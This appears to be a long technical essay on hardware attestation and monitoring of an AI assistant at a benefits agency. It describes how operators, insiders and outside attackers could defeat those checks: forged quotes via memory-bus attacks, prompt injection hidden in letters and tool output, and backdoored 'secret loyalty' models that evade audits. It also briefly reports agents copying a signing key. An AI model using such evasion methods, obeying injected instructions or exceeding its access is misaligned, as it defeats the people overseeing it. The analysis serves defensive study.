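| Has the household reported new income since March? | To update payments | 2 if yes |
| Has it moved in the past year? | To send letters to the right address | 1 if yes |
| Do more than two adults live there? | To work out the correct rate | 1 if yes |

The fraud team investigates every household with three points or more. A family that reports a new job and moves to be near it gets three points, even though it has told the agency everything it was supposed to.

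Every part of the role signal is in order. The model, prompt, tool and monitor match version 7 of the manifest. If each question needs one search with one result, the 2,000 households require 6,000 results, or 150 an hour over a 40-hour week, well below the limit of 400. Each caseworker asks only about her own cases, so even a check against the staffing system passes. The quotes are valid and the log is accurate. The assistant never scores anyone, because the scores are calculated in the spreadsheet, which the chip doesn't measure.

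Hardware provides little protection here. A monitor that stored earlier requests might detect 40 people asking the same three questions, but an ordinary annual review of claims would look much the same. A judge that required a stated purpose would receive whatever reason the caseworkers typed, which they might sincerely believe if the memo had described the exercise as a check on data quality.

The agency could narrow the assistant's answers so that, for example, it tells a caseworker that a payment needs updating without mentioning the income. This would make scoring harder but also make the assistant less useful for its proper job.

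Requiring fraud investigators to record their reason for opening each case would probably help more, because an auditor could then compare those cases with the signed log. The log might show that caseworkers had asked the same three questions about nearly every household under investigation. That would give the auditor a good reason to ask for the spreadsheet, though it would not prove why the team chose those households.

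### Switching the signal off

An operator can also stop producing quotes. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that a verifier must have privileges it can grant or withhold, because logging results that nobody checks does nothing for security. When a quote is missing, the benefits agency's case database can withhold the files, and with Private Cloud Compute, the user's phone withholds the request. X could have denied Grok an audience, but only if xAI had chosen to enforce the rule against itself.

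Access also has to stay withheld when withholding it disrupts work. Suppose a faulty firmware update makes the assistant's server fail attestation. Caseworkers across the agency lose their search tool, and someone suggests letting the server in without a quote until engineers fix the fault. If the IT department can grant that exception, the manager can create a fault to get one. An exception should need the same signatures as a new manifest and should expire automatically.

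Large data centres have the same difficulty, with far more money at stake. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a check that fails by mistake could mark hardware worth millions as unfit for use, and that widespread failures could leave an entire AI supercomputer idle. It wants attestation to be reliable enough that nearly every failure reflects a real problem. Until then, honest operators will sometimes have good reason to override a failed check, and a dishonest operator can give the same reason.

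### A leased model with an off-switch

A 2023 prototype requires something from an outside party for every query, which that party can withhold. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) presents it as a joint project with Mithril Security, a start-up that works on enclaves. A custodian owns a powerful AI model, and a borrower wants to run it on the borrower's own machines. The custodian wants to keep the weights secret, get reliable figures on the borrower's usage, and be able to shut the model down.

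Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* explains how the prototype, AIGovTool, works. The borrower starts a server with an enclave that contains the control software but no model. The enclave sends attestation evidence to the custodian's server, which checks that the enclave is genuine and runs the expected code. The two then agree on an encryption key, and the custodian sends the model over the encrypted connection. Before answering each query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the user has quota left. It refuses the query if the quota has run out or the custodian has shut down its server.

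This design defends against several of the operator's methods. An operator who can't extract the weights from the enclave can't run a second copy. Relaying the enclave's evidence doesn't help either, because only the enclave has the key to decrypt the model. Cutting the connection to the custodian only stops the service, as would a fault at the custodian's end.

Mithril Security demonstrated the system with COVIDNet, a specialised medical model, on an Intel processor with SGX, an earlier kind of enclave than TDX. The Future of Life Institute cautioned that the prototype wasn't yet ready for use, because it ran on CPUs and some attacks on the hardware still needed countermeasures. Millet later confirmed in *Mithril Security Summer Update* that the system was still a proof of concept limited to SGX, and said that the underlying software, BlindAI, was unrealistic for large language models because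 it didn't support GPUs.

Mithril Security no longer maintains BlindAI. Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi of the security company Quarkslab tested its server-side components, but their audit of BlindAI doesn't cover the quota and off-switch that AIGovTool added.

The quota also counts queries regardless of their purpose. A borrower that leased a language model to translate medical leaflets could use the same quota to score claimants. The custodian would see normal use and have no reason to turn the model off.

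### When a state compels the provider

A government can order a cloud provider to do openly what a dishonest operator would have to hide, such as installing a doctored build and adding its hash to the reference values. The Trusted Computing Group concedes that an unexplained hash means nothing in this situation. A hash becomes useful when customers can connect it to an independent audit or to software anyone can inspect.

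A public log makes such an order harder to keep secret. Under Apple's design, users' devices won't send readable requests to a build that isn't in the log, so the government would also have to order the company to list the doctored one. The government would have trouble confining the attack to one person, because a third-party relay hides the user's internet address and the load balancer picks a group of servers without information about who sent the request. The company would have to run the doctored build on much of the service to be sure of reaching the target.

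These protections have gaps. Apple has up to 90 days to publish its software, which gives a government some time before outsiders can examine the build. Apple also writes the phone software that checks the log, so a government could order the company to change that instead.

Apple says that attestation for servers in Google's data centres uses at least two roots of trust from independent vendors wherever a compromised component could leak users' data. Google Cloud says that Apple and Google jointly developed the host software as open source so that outsiders can examine it. Two roots of trust help protect against one corrupt supplier, but Apple, Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies, so a single government could give orders to all of them.

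The head of the benefits agency works for the state, so a minister could instruct her to sign a manifest that permits fraud scoring. The role signal would then correctly show that the assistant was doing authorised work. Only courts, legislators or protesters could challenge the instruction, though a published manifest would at least show them what she had approved and when.

### Who holds the keys

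All these defences depend on hardware that its owner can't overrule. People objected to this long before anyone proposed it for AI. When computer makers began to install TPMs, the free-software activist Richard Stallman called the technology "treacherous computing". The cryptographer Ross Anderson warned that whoever controlled its infrastructure would gain enormous power, and compared this to making everybody use the same bank. One early motive for the technology was digital rights management (DRM), which limits what customers can do with the music and films they buy. Mithril Security describes its enclave as a form of DRM for AI.

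Some critics proposed an owner override, which would let someone physically present at a computer make it attest to software it wasn't running. Members of the Trusted Computing Group refused to adopt it. The override makes some sense for a personal computer, whose owner may not want a software company to dictate which programs run on it. But at the benefits agency, it would let the IT manager obtain a valid quote for any software. A role signal can't restrain an operator who can override it, so someone else has to hold the override power.

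A supplier that holds the key to the model's weights could abuse it by cutting off the assistant during a contract dispute, or by raising the price once the agency depended on it. The Future of Life Institute suggests that a country such as the United States could lease advanced models to its allies under this kind of control. An ally whose hospitals relied on the model would then have to worry that another country could switch it off. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use hardware controls to expand surveillance and suppress legitimate activities, and they call for rules on who may see the information and how they may use it.

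Dividing the keys among several parties makes it harder for one of them to abuse the system, although each additional key-holder can also block a legitimate change. The head and the auditor could both sign the manifest, while a separate organisation released the database password. An independent agent could hold a spare key to the weights and hand it over if the supplier went bankrupt or broke the contract. Millet listed ownership by several parties among the features planned for AIGovTool.

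The objection has less force when the owner has power over other people. Someone who buys a laptop has a strong case for deciding what it runs, but an IT department that handles the records of thousands of households has a much weaker one, because those households can't take their claims elsewhere and would benefit from an assistant that the department can't secretly repurpose. Chip licensing is harder to defend on these grounds, because whoever issued the licences could stop work on other people's machines, including those of many who had never agreed to the arrangement.

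## Physical attacks on the hardware that signs

Every defence against the IT manager so far assumes that nobody can copy the signing key out of a chip. That assumption is weakest against people who can open the machine. A misaligned model can't do that, and an outside attacker would first have to get into the building. An operator often owns the building, and a data centre's technicians work in it every day.

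The benefits agency rents its servers, so the manager can't open them. But the manager can buy a server, and a key copied from that one may be just as useful.

### What a copied key is worth

Suppose the manager buys a second-hand server with a processor that the verifier accepts, and copies the key that Intel certified for it. The manager can then use any computer to sign a quote that contains the approved measurements and the case database's fresh nonce. The quote will pass every check, even though the approved software isn't running on that computer.

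Channel binding doesn't help, because the manager can put the hash of any public key in the quote and keep the matching private key on an ordinary computer. Key release also fails, because the service would encrypt the database password with the manager's public key. An assistant with no monitor can then read the case files, and the manager can sign log entries in the monitor's name.

An attacker can sometimes copy a key without opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation key in AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

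### TEE.fail

The best-known physical attack on current servers is TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik published in October 2025. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, to watch data pass between the processor and memory. *Poster: TEE.fail*, a summary by Chuang, Seto and colleagues for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, says hobbyists could build the equipment for under $1,000 using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000, a figure the summary cites from *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, a 2020 paper by Lee, Jung and colleagues.

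On a fifth-generation Intel Xeon server, the team used information from one signing operation to recover the key that Intel certifies for each platform. The machine's attestation status was "UpToDate", so a verifier that required every available patch would still have accepted its quotes. With this key, the researchers could sign a quote for any SGX or TDX software without running an enclave. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected.

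On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from a standard cryptography library running in a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but not from someone with a probe on the wires.

The attack also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation, although the researchers did not break the GPU itself. A confidential virtual machine on the CPU normally attests to the connection to the GPU. The researchers forged the CPU's evidence and then presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They ran two applications outside any enclave, one of them a front end for a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. At the benefits agency, the case database would receive passing results for the CPU and the GPU from an assistant running without either protection.

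### Encryption that repeats itself

TEE.fail works because server processors encrypt identical data at the same address to identical ciphertext as long as the encryption key stays the same. An observer can't decrypt the ciphertext directly but can recognise repeats. Suppose a program looks up one of 16 known values at each step, and the next four bits of its secret key determine which one. Someone who has already seen the ciphertext of all 16 values can tell which one the program fetched, and so learn those four bits.

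Two other protections are missing. Integrity protection would let the processor detect altered ciphertext, and replay protection, or freshness, would let it detect that someone had restored an old copy.

Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers had both, and varied the encryption at every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave this up to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. Intel has indicated that no microcode update (a patch to the processor's built-in instructions) can change the encryption engine in existing processors.

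Three other attacks exploit the same weaknesses:

| Attack | Memory | Access and equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Physical access; under $1,000 | Copied an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Limited physical access; under €50 | Read and changed SGX-protected memory; also broke AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Copied a key that can sign SGX and TDX quotes; took other keys from an AMD virtual machine |
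| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | One brief visit and control of the host's software; $159 in parts | Made TDX sign a false measurement; read another virtual machine's memory |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory. Before TEE.fail, an agency could have avoided the published attacks by renting newer machines.

WireTap and TEE.fail only read the traffic on the wires, while Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a board that makes a memory module discard chosen writes without the processor noticing. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly. An attacker can install the board in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack from software.

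In one demonstration, the researchers started a virtual machine of their own and overwrote its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. The processor then signed a report containing the false measurement. An operator could use this method to get a false quote without copying any key. Checking the runtime registers wouldn't reveal the fraud, because the rogue software could extend them with the approved digests.

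In a second demonstration, they switched someone else's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory and restored the original setting. Its attestation looked the same afterwards. If that machine ran the benefits monitor, the copied memory would include the database password and the key that signs verdicts.

Intel had recommended cryptographic integrity, a stronger memory setting, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This setting stops the debug-mode attack. It doesn't stop the false measurement, because the attacker is changing the records of a virtual machine that uses the attacker's own encryption key. The effect on AMD's processors is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

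### Whether physical attacks should count

The manufacturers do not regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel says its memory encryption offers no integrity or replay protection against attackers with physical access, and that it stated these limits in 2021. It declined to give WireTap and Battering RAM a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. Both companies took the same position on DDRop in September 2026.

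The security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). He writes that the attacks do need physical access, "but that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against."

The manufacturers published the exclusion before these attacks appeared, and an enclave still protects against an administrator who works only through software. But Schneier is right about why many people use enclaves. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency system, handles millions of dollars a month and relies on TDX so that users don't have to trust the operators. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

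The Confidential Computing Consortium has a more modest aim, to make attacks by a machine's owner uneconomic, but this is also hard to achieve when the parts for DDRop's board cost $159. The board's designs are public, though an attacker still needs a server and some skill, which raise the total cost. A criminal group might pay far more than that for the income and family details of thousands of households.

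The manufacturers' exclusion of physical attacks may be acceptable to the head of the benefits programme if she is worried about her own IT department and the machine sits in a cloud company's data centre. If the IT department runs the server in its own basement, the manufacturers have excluded physical attacks by the very people she is worried about.

### Tying the key to a machine and a place

The simplest defence is to keep the machine somewhere guarded. A cloud company already has locks, cameras and staff checks, and the agency's rent covers them. But an ordinary attestation quote doesn't show that the machine is in that data centre, because attestation certifies what code is running but not where (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025, *Proof of Cloud*).

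Several schemes add this information. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, compares five of them, including his own:

| Scheme | Hardware | Who vouches for the machine | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD SEV-SNP | A cloud company registered with AMD | Seemingly open only to cloud companies |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | Intel SGX and TDX | The machine's owner | Works only with Intel's attestation software |
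| TEE Anchor | Intel, AMD and Arm | Any organisation | About 5 milliseconds per check on Intel |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | Intel TDX, in the prototype | The cloud company, through a TPM | 300 to 550 milliseconds per TPM quote |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Machines in a shared register | Several organisations, by majority vote | Physical visits and other costly evidence |

In TEE Anchor, the organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier. After checking the quote as usual, the verifier compares this identifier with the one in the attestation evidence or the manufacturer's certificate.

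This would stop the manager with the second-hand server, because Intel's certificate ties the copied key to the processor it came from, and nobody has vouched for that processor. The database still needs channel binding to stop borrowed quotes.

The protection ends if someone tampers with an approved machine, because a key copied from it carries an approved identifier and can sign quotes anywhere. Sakurai excludes this case and leaves physical security to the organisation. The certificates, like the reference values, have to come from outside the IT department. The cloud company could sign the certificates, or the outside auditor could do so after a visit.

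Researchers have also found problems with channel binding, which ties attestation evidence to an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of doing this. None prevented an attack in which a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp was among the affected systems.

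Sakurai argues that checking the machine's identity largely solves this problem. In his view, a sound binding covers the server's own key as well as a nonce, so it fails only if a private key leaks from the enclave, which requires physical access. This conclusion holds only if no software bug leaks keys, and someone defending a real system can't safely assume that.

### Trusting the people in the building

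In all of these schemes, the party that guards the machine is part of the root of trust. Rezabek and colleagues accept this because a cloud company caught attacking its own customers would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. That argument is reasonable for a company's policy, but it applies less to a technician paid by a criminal group or a government that orders the company to cooperate. De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders, legal compulsion and tampering during delivery as ways to get a board installed.

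Reputation also deters only people who expect to be caught. According to KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works, an attacker with access to the motherboard can carry out that attack without leaving a trace.

TEE.fail and DDRop require both control of the host's software and access to its memory slots. A data centre can therefore make insider attacks harder by denying administrative rights to the technicians who open the machines and keeping administrators out of the room, so that one corrupt employee isn't enough. An agency with a server in its basement may lack this protection because it has only one person for both jobs.

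Tamper-evident enclosures can help to check on insiders. A numbered seal on the server's case would show that somebody had opened it. Seals cost little per machine, but someone has to inspect them, and the agency has to trust the inspector. The agency also learns that a case was opened only at the next inspection. With monthly inspections, a copied key might work for a month before anyone knew to revoke it.

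Stronger enclosures can erase the keys inside them when someone breaks in. Rob Stubbs, commenting on Schneier's post, suggests that protecting a whole server would take the anti-tamper mechanisms found in hardware security modules. Those modules are small and do a narrow job, whereas a server has dozens of parts that technicians need to replace.

A state would be even harder to keep out. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya treats seals as one useful layer but considers full assurance against a highly capable attacker unlikely in the near future, if ever.

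### Revocation and better memory

Once the agency learns that someone has copied a key, it can stop accepting that key. The manufacturer may be slow to act, so Sakurai lets the organisation that vouched for a machine withdraw the certificate it issued. In his tests, checking the list of withdrawn certificates added less than a millisecond. The agency has to trust whoever keeps the list to act promptly and to cut machines off only for good reason.

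But someone has to discover the theft first, and a key copied in a private workshop looks the same in use as one that never left its chip. DDRop's false measurement involves no copied key, so investigators would have to find the board or evidence of the visit. Intel also couldn't sensibly revoke every vulnerable processor, because that would shut down the honest users too. Chuang and colleagues say their results affect nearly every server enclave on the market.

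Better memory encryption would remove the cause. The processor would have to vary the ciphertext at every write and check that each value it reads is unaltered and current. Doing this for a terabyte of memory takes extra storage and time, and Chuang and colleagues say it needs more research. Customers would also have to buy new processors. They would still have to trust the manufacturer, but could worry less about everyone who handles the machine after it leaves the factory.

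### Checking without a chip that both sides trust

Cankaya's proposal for MIRI concerns an AI agreement between rival states, such as the United States and China, and avoids the need for a signing chip that both trust. Neither state would accept a processor the other had made. Inspection can't rule out sabotage, because researchers have hidden it in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both parties could trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

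The proposed system records what goes in and out of a group of AI servers, then checks a sample:

1. A device on the network cable, called a tap, hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the other state, the verifier. The owner of the servers keeps the data.
2. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching data to an isolated room at its own site.
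3. In that room, each side's own computer runs the recorded work again and checks that it produces the recorded output. It also checks whether the model and its use were permitted.
4. A result leaves the room only if the two computers agree, and it normally reveals little beyond the hashes.

Each side has to trust only the computers it supplied. The parts both sides rely on are simple optical ones, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. A splitter also lets the owner see everything the verifier's tap sends out and confirm that it contains only hashes.

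Sampling works well against frequent cheating. If 1% of the recorded requests break the rules, a random sample of 500 has a 99.3% chance of including at least one of them. If only one request in a million does, the chance is about 0.05%. The computers in the room also have to recognise a violation when the sample contains one. Cankaya considers the hardest case to be a permitted model put to a forbidden use, and proposes AI inspectors to look for it. These inspectors would have the same trouble that the benefits monitor has with a fraud team that asks only ordinary questions.

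Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are targets for a system that nobody has built in full. The working paper leaves several engineering questions open, including how much of a server's outgoing traffic can be reproduced exactly. The two sides also need a way to tell cheating from a technical fault, since either could cause a hash mismatch.

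The proposal also depends heavily on physical security. Someone who ran a second cable around the tap could send traffic that never appeared in the hashes. Cankaya therefore calls for continuous monitoring of the cables and of everyone who enters the building, with guards from diverse backgrounds if necessary. The benefits agency could hardly justify this for one assistant, but it could have its outside auditor record hashes of the server's traffic and rerun a small sample at the agency, provided the server also saved the random numbers and software settings needed to repeat each answer.

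## Against outside attackers

Few outside attackers can get into the building that houses the benefits agency's servers, so they usually come in over a network or through something the agency reads, downloads or depends on. How much the role signal helps depends largely on where they enter.

### A hijacked host

Suppose a criminal group steals an administrator's password at the cloud company and takes over the physical server that runs the assistant. The group then controls the hypervisor, the software that creates and manages virtual machines. On an ordinary server, it could read the assistant's memory, copy the database password and rewrite the monitor's rules.

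Engineers designed enclaves for this situation. NVIDIA says its design stops an administrator from reading the protected memory or attaching ordinary debugging tools. It should also stop an attacker from taking unencrypted weights from the server's storage, or keys from the places where cloud software normally keeps them. The group could start its own altered assistant, but the attestation quote wouldn't match, so the case database wouldn't open any files.

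The signal therefore prevents this attack if the processor works as intended. The group can still shut the assistant down. It could also attack the case database, which runs on another machine, and read the files there.

Researchers keep finding flaws that let attackers weaken the protection without physical access to the machine. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint review by Google and Intel. According to SecurityWeek, the review found five vulnerabilities and 35 other bugs and weaknesses. One of the vulnerabilities affected live migration, which moves a running virtual machine from one server to another. During the move, the host could change the virtual machine's settings after Intel's software had checked them but before it used them. This let the host switch on debug mode and read the virtual machine's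 private memory.

*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes a different flaw, found in AMD's processors. The attack targets the stack pointer, which records where a running program keeps its current working data. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, a malicious hypervisor could flip an undocumented setting and corrupt the pointer inside a protected virtual machine on the same processor core. The program then works from the wrong data. The researchers reported stealing keys and passwords without ever seeing decrypted memory. SecurityWeek reports that AMD rated the flaw as low severity and said patches for its server processors had been available since July 2025. The low rating is hard to reconcile with the purpose of SEV-SNP, which is to protect a virtual machine from its hypervisor.

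Vulnerabilities can affect the quote too. A joint review by Intel and Microsoft found three flaws that let an attacker forge a virtual machine's attestation data or take over Intel's TDX software completely. The verifier's comparison with the reference values doesn't help if the attacker can forge the measurement.

Manufacturers can fix these flaws with an update, unlike the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploits. The verifier can then reject machines without the update, because the quote includes the patch level. But this works only once an update exists. Google and Intel carried out their review in the second and third quarters of 2025, and Intel (2026) published its advisory, rated high severity, on February 10, 2026. Before then, a machine with every published update could have had the migration flaw and still passed the patch check.

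### Instructions hidden in a letter

Prompt injection through hidden text leaves the quote valid. For example, hidden text in a claimant's letter might tell the assistant to look up an ex-partner's address, or to report that the agency has already verified the claimant's income.

*Attestation is All You Need* calls a system in this position a "hijacked authorized agent". It has all the permissions of the person it works for, so password checks and file permissions don't stop it. On a supercomputer, the network has to allow the agent's encrypted connection to the language model, so the agent could send data out over that connection.

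AEGIS, the defence proposed in the paper, gives each agent a constraint profile that limits which files it can use, which network addresses it can contact, which tools it can run, how much time and memory it can use, and how data can move between projects and agents. A person can write the profile by hand or start from a template, or a language model can infer it from the task. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number so that an attacker can't substitute a looser one. On each computer, a small program in the kernel watches six types of system call.

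The researchers tested four attacks, three times each, on a real server. They also ran each attack in a simulation that recorded how much data it sent in total:

| Attack | How it works | Bytes sent before detection (median) | Bytes sent in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned file | Shared data contains hidden instructions | 68 | 68 |
| Shared computer | Another user's job leaves instructions in a temporary folder | 50 | 50 |
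| Compromised tool | A tool returns instructions with its output | 519 | 519 |
| Coordinated agents | One agent leaves data in a shared folder and another sends it out | 503 | 521 |

AEGIS detected all 12 attempts on the real server, in about half a second. But the last two columns are almost identical, which suggests that the agents had sent nearly everything before AEGIS detected them. Larger thefts can also be quick. At four bytes per token, 60,000 case files of 2,000 tokens each come to about 480 megabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in 0.4 seconds. AEGIS reveals an attack like this and can stop what follows, but it can't reliably prevent a fast one.

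AEGIS's 75% detection rate without its list of known injection patterns comes from the simulation, where it caught three of four attacks. It missed the compromised tool, which the list had caught. Switching off each of four specialised checks in turn let exactly one attack through each time. With rules about file paths alone, AEGIS caught none. These results show that each check worked on the attack it was meant for, but four attacks are too few to show what share of unfamiliar ones AEGIS would catch.

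AEGIS also raised no false alarms across the 42 actions in six harmless workflows, which included an analysis of genetic data and two agents working together. Even if the actions were independent, this result would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7% per action.

Despite the paper's title, the evidence from AEGIS isn't rooted in hardware. A software service on each computer signs it, and the paper describes no chip that protects the key or measures the service. The design assumes that the defender controls the scheduler, the verifier, and every computer's kernel and monitoring software. An attacker with administrator rights could therefore sign reports that the agent was behaving normally. Running the agent, kernel and monitoring software in a confidential virtual machine would let a quote cover all three, but an attacker who then broke into the kernel could still falsify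 the reports.

AEGIS would also miss the letter that makes the assistant lie about the claimant's income, because the assistant would run an ordinary search and give a false answer without touching a forbidden file or address. A plan fixed in advance, as in KNOX, would block an extra search for the ex-partner but not the false answer.

### Real signatures on injected requests

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) studies agents that sign software changes and documents for their operators. Keeping the private key in a hardware keystore prevents an agent from reading or leaking it. But the agent can still request signatures, and the hardware can't distinguish a request the operator wanted from one planted in an email. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, because a program uses its authority on behalf of the wrong person.

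Sambrook and Sovio tested agents built on three language models that tend to follow instructions hidden in documents they read. They hid instructions to sign a different file, to sign an extra file before starting the task, or to print the private key. Without the researchers' defences, the attacks succeeded in 26 of 144 runs (18.1%).

That figure combines two set-ups. In the key-printing tests, the key was in an ordinary file, and the attack succeeded in 8 of 36 runs. In the signing tests, the key was already in the keystore, and 18 of 108 attacks succeeded, so about 17% is the better figure for the keystore alone. The keystore made copying the key impossible, since there was no file to read, but it didn't stop the agent from misusing the key.

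With all the defences on, none of the 144 attacks worked. The main defence against misuse is a program in front of the keystore that blocks requests to sign anything except a document the operator has registered. The operator registers the document's hash before the agent reads anything from outside. If the operator can't specify the document in advance, a person has to approve the request.

The tests give little evidence of how well that person would do. In the attack tests, nobody answered the approval requests, so they timed out and counted as refusals. In the test of harmless requests, software gave approval automatically. A busy reviewer might well approve some malicious requests.

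The system also has a judge, a language model that compares each request with what the user originally asked for. The judge blocked all 60 attempts when an attacker replaced "contract.txt" with a file called "appendix_b.txt", but none of 60 when the replacement was called "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". Sambrook and Sovio treat this as a central finding and design the system so that its security never depends on the judge.

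These attacks were run with a software stand-in for the keystore, though the code also passed its integration tests on a real TPM. The prototype's log has no protection against tampering, so an investigator couldn't rely on it after a break-in.

The benefits monitor has the same weakness as the keystore, since its signature on an approved search doesn't show whether a caseworker or a letter prompted the search. The agency could also fix the target in advance. When a caseworker opens a case, the case system could send the case number to the monitor before the assistant reads any letters, and the monitor could block searches for anyone outside that case. That would prevent the search for the ex-partner. The caseworker would have to approve any search that needs a second household's file, and she should do so only after seeing the second case number.

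### Corruption before approval

An attacker can also corrupt the model before the head of the programme signs the manifest. IAPS distinguishes replacing a finished model with a poisoned copy from poisoning its training data. The role signal reveals a replacement made after approval. IAPS recommends periodically checking deployed models against reference hashes, ideally through a hardware-protected channel.

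The signal cannot detect poisoning that happens before approval, because the manifest then lists the corrupted model's hash. The signal also helps the attacker slightly, since no one can replace the corrupted model with a clean one unnoticed.

Poisoning may not take much data. IAPS cites a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker would have to plant 250,000 for 250 to survive. IAPS calculates that those 250,000 would be only 0.00029% of the training data for a model with five trillion parameters. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any the researchers tested.

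Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find a planted loyalty after training. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 to serve one politician in a narrow set of conversations. If a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

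The audits looked only at what the models wrote, not at their weights. Lamerton and Roger used five techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties or writing the start of its answer for it, and made 30 attempts with each technique on each model. They varied how much the auditor knew:

| What the auditor knew | Detection rate for each technique |
|---|---|
| That the model might have a hidden aim | 0% |
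| That it might be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| Also what kind of conversation triggers the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician's name, but not the trigger | 0% to 17% |

An automated auditor that held whole conversations with the models also could not tell them from unaltered ones unless it knew both the name and the trigger. When it knew both, it drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three models. But the smallest unaltered model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, so even this result was hard to interpret.

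A real auditor wouldn't know whom to suspect. Testing 100 possible beneficiaries with 50 possible triggers, at 20 conversations per combination, would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger suggest that methods that examine a model's internals may do better, but they didn't test any. Their models were also less dangerous than a real attacker's might be, because the loyalty often failed to appear in conversations unlike the ones used in training.

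Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations for how worrying they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the attacker. At 3.125%, one of three did. A random hundred would contain about 12 poisoned conversations in the first case and 3 in the second, so Claude Haiku 4.5 probably missed more than half of them, but one clear example could still be enough to start an investigation.

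This kind of check needs the training data and some assurance that it is the right data. Provenance records help with both. IAPS wants developers to record where and when they collected each piece of web data, which model wrote any synthetic data, and how they filtered or changed the data. Signed evidence about training, as in PAL*M, could then link the checked dataset to the finished model. Without that link, a dishonest supplier could hand over a clean dataset and train the model on another.

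If someone discovers that a particular website was poisoned, the records can also show which models were trained on it, and attested hashes can show which servers run those models. Otherwise, every model from the same supplier would be suspect.

A poisoned document can still have a correct source, date and hash, and its text may look harmless. Provenance records show where to look for poisoned data, but they don't help much if nobody recognises it. IAPS describes an attack called Phantom Transfer in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after being told exactly how the attack worked.

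Training is also harder to verify than a finished model. The weights change at every step, so there is no fixed reference hash, and repeating the run usually gives slightly different weights. IAPS suggests saving a snapshot at each step but expects storage to be a problem. Saving 100 gigabytes of weights at each of 100,000 steps would take 10 petabytes. The benefits agency downloaded its model and may have received no training records. If so, it can verify that it has the published file but little about how the publisher made it.

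Attackers can corrupt the rest of the software in the same way. A reproducible build would show that the loader matches its source code, but not whether someone had planted a flaw in that code before the auditor approved it.

### Control of the verifier or the keys

An attacker who can't break the enclave may be able to compromise the services that check its quotes instead. These services have administrators and passwords like any other, and taking over one of them can remove the need to break the enclave.

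| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The reference values | Add the hash of a doctored loader, so that an accurate quote from it passes | A public log of reference values, if someone reads it |
| The verifier's signing key | Sign a passing result for any machine, with no quote at all | A second verifier that has no record of a valid quote |
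| The key-release service | Take the database password and log in directly | Searches in the database's log that the monitor never approved |

In all three cases, the role signal alone fails to detect the attack, and in the first two it also gives the case database misleading information. In July, OpenAI's agents copied a signing key from a shared service, which shows that signing keys are realistic targets.

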